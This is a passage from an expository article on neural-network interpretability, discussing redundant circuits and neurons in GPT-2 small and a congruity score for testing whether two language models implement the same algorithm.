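This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to file a circuit as official documentation of an AI system, which is Mahale's concern. It is weaker evidence about how many mechanisms GPT-2 small has. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, while others had up to 10,000, and we shouldn't expect a fragment to behave like a complete circuit. Different ablations also remove different information, so the resulting circuits are answers to different questions. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits from one method and first checked that each preserved most of the model's accuracy.

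### Redundancy in the network

Several valid subgraphs could also be a correct finding, in which case it is a mistake to expect only one. In the XOR network at the start of this section, a search that returned P on one run and D on another would be right both times, because the network contains both. GPT-2 small has some redundancy of this kind, with two ways of detecting a repeated name and several heads that can replace the name movers.

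Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between noise in the search, several minimal subgraphs that do the same job, and separate pathways that the model itself uses. They have direct evidence of noise and of interchangeable subgraphs. Their results are also consistent with separate pathways, but they say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence for these pathways.

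Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested redundancy among individual neurons. One prompt is a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", which the model can reach by first identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with values from a simpler question that asks for the main character, and the model then often answered "Simba". Yavuz repeated this for other two-step questions in three language models, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

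The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident.

These neurons are redundant, but they don't need to be separate mechanisms. Their effects roughly added up. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points and each of the 12 neurons reduces its lead by half a point. Any five neurons can then change the answer, so two groups with no neurons in common can each do it. With a lead of 4 points, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. This would explain why confidence matters. Someone counting subgraphs would find hundreds of sufficient groups, while a high-level model might need only one variable, spread across all 12 neurons.

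### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva try to find out whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what algorithm either one uses. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't examine every such network, so they create variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. They assume that each variant still uses its original model's algorithm.

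They then compare activations. Two models are close if a linear function can convert the activations of each into those of the other with little error. For models M and N, the test asks whether M is closer to its own variant than to N, and whether N is closer to its own variant than to M. If p and q are the proportions of trials in which the answer is yes, then

congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|.

If M and N implement the same algorithm, a variant should be closer than the other model about half the time, so p and q should both be about 0.5 and the congruity about 1. If the variant is always closer, p and q are both 1 and the congruity is 0. If it is closer 80% of the time, the congruity is 0.4.

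Sun and Toneva first checked the test on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are identical.

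Sun and Toneva then applied the test to IOI. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of various sizes share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could study IOI in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

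The agreement with earlier work is encouraging, but families of models differ in many ways besides their algorithm for IOI, including their training data. Any of these differences could make activations more similar within a family than between families. Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech, and got a congruity of 0.48. This is higher than the average between two sorting algorithms, although predicting text and naming parts of speech are presumably less alike than two ways of sorting a list. The score may be high partly because both sets of activations come from the same network.

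Even a reliable score would not identify the algorithm or the edges that carry it out. It also would not show how detailed the match is, because that depends on which alterations Sun and Toneva allow when they create variants. A useful next step would be to compare GPT-2 and Pythia on a task that both are known to solve in the same way. If congruity between the families stayed near 0.13 on that task, we could infer little about their algorithms from the IOI result.
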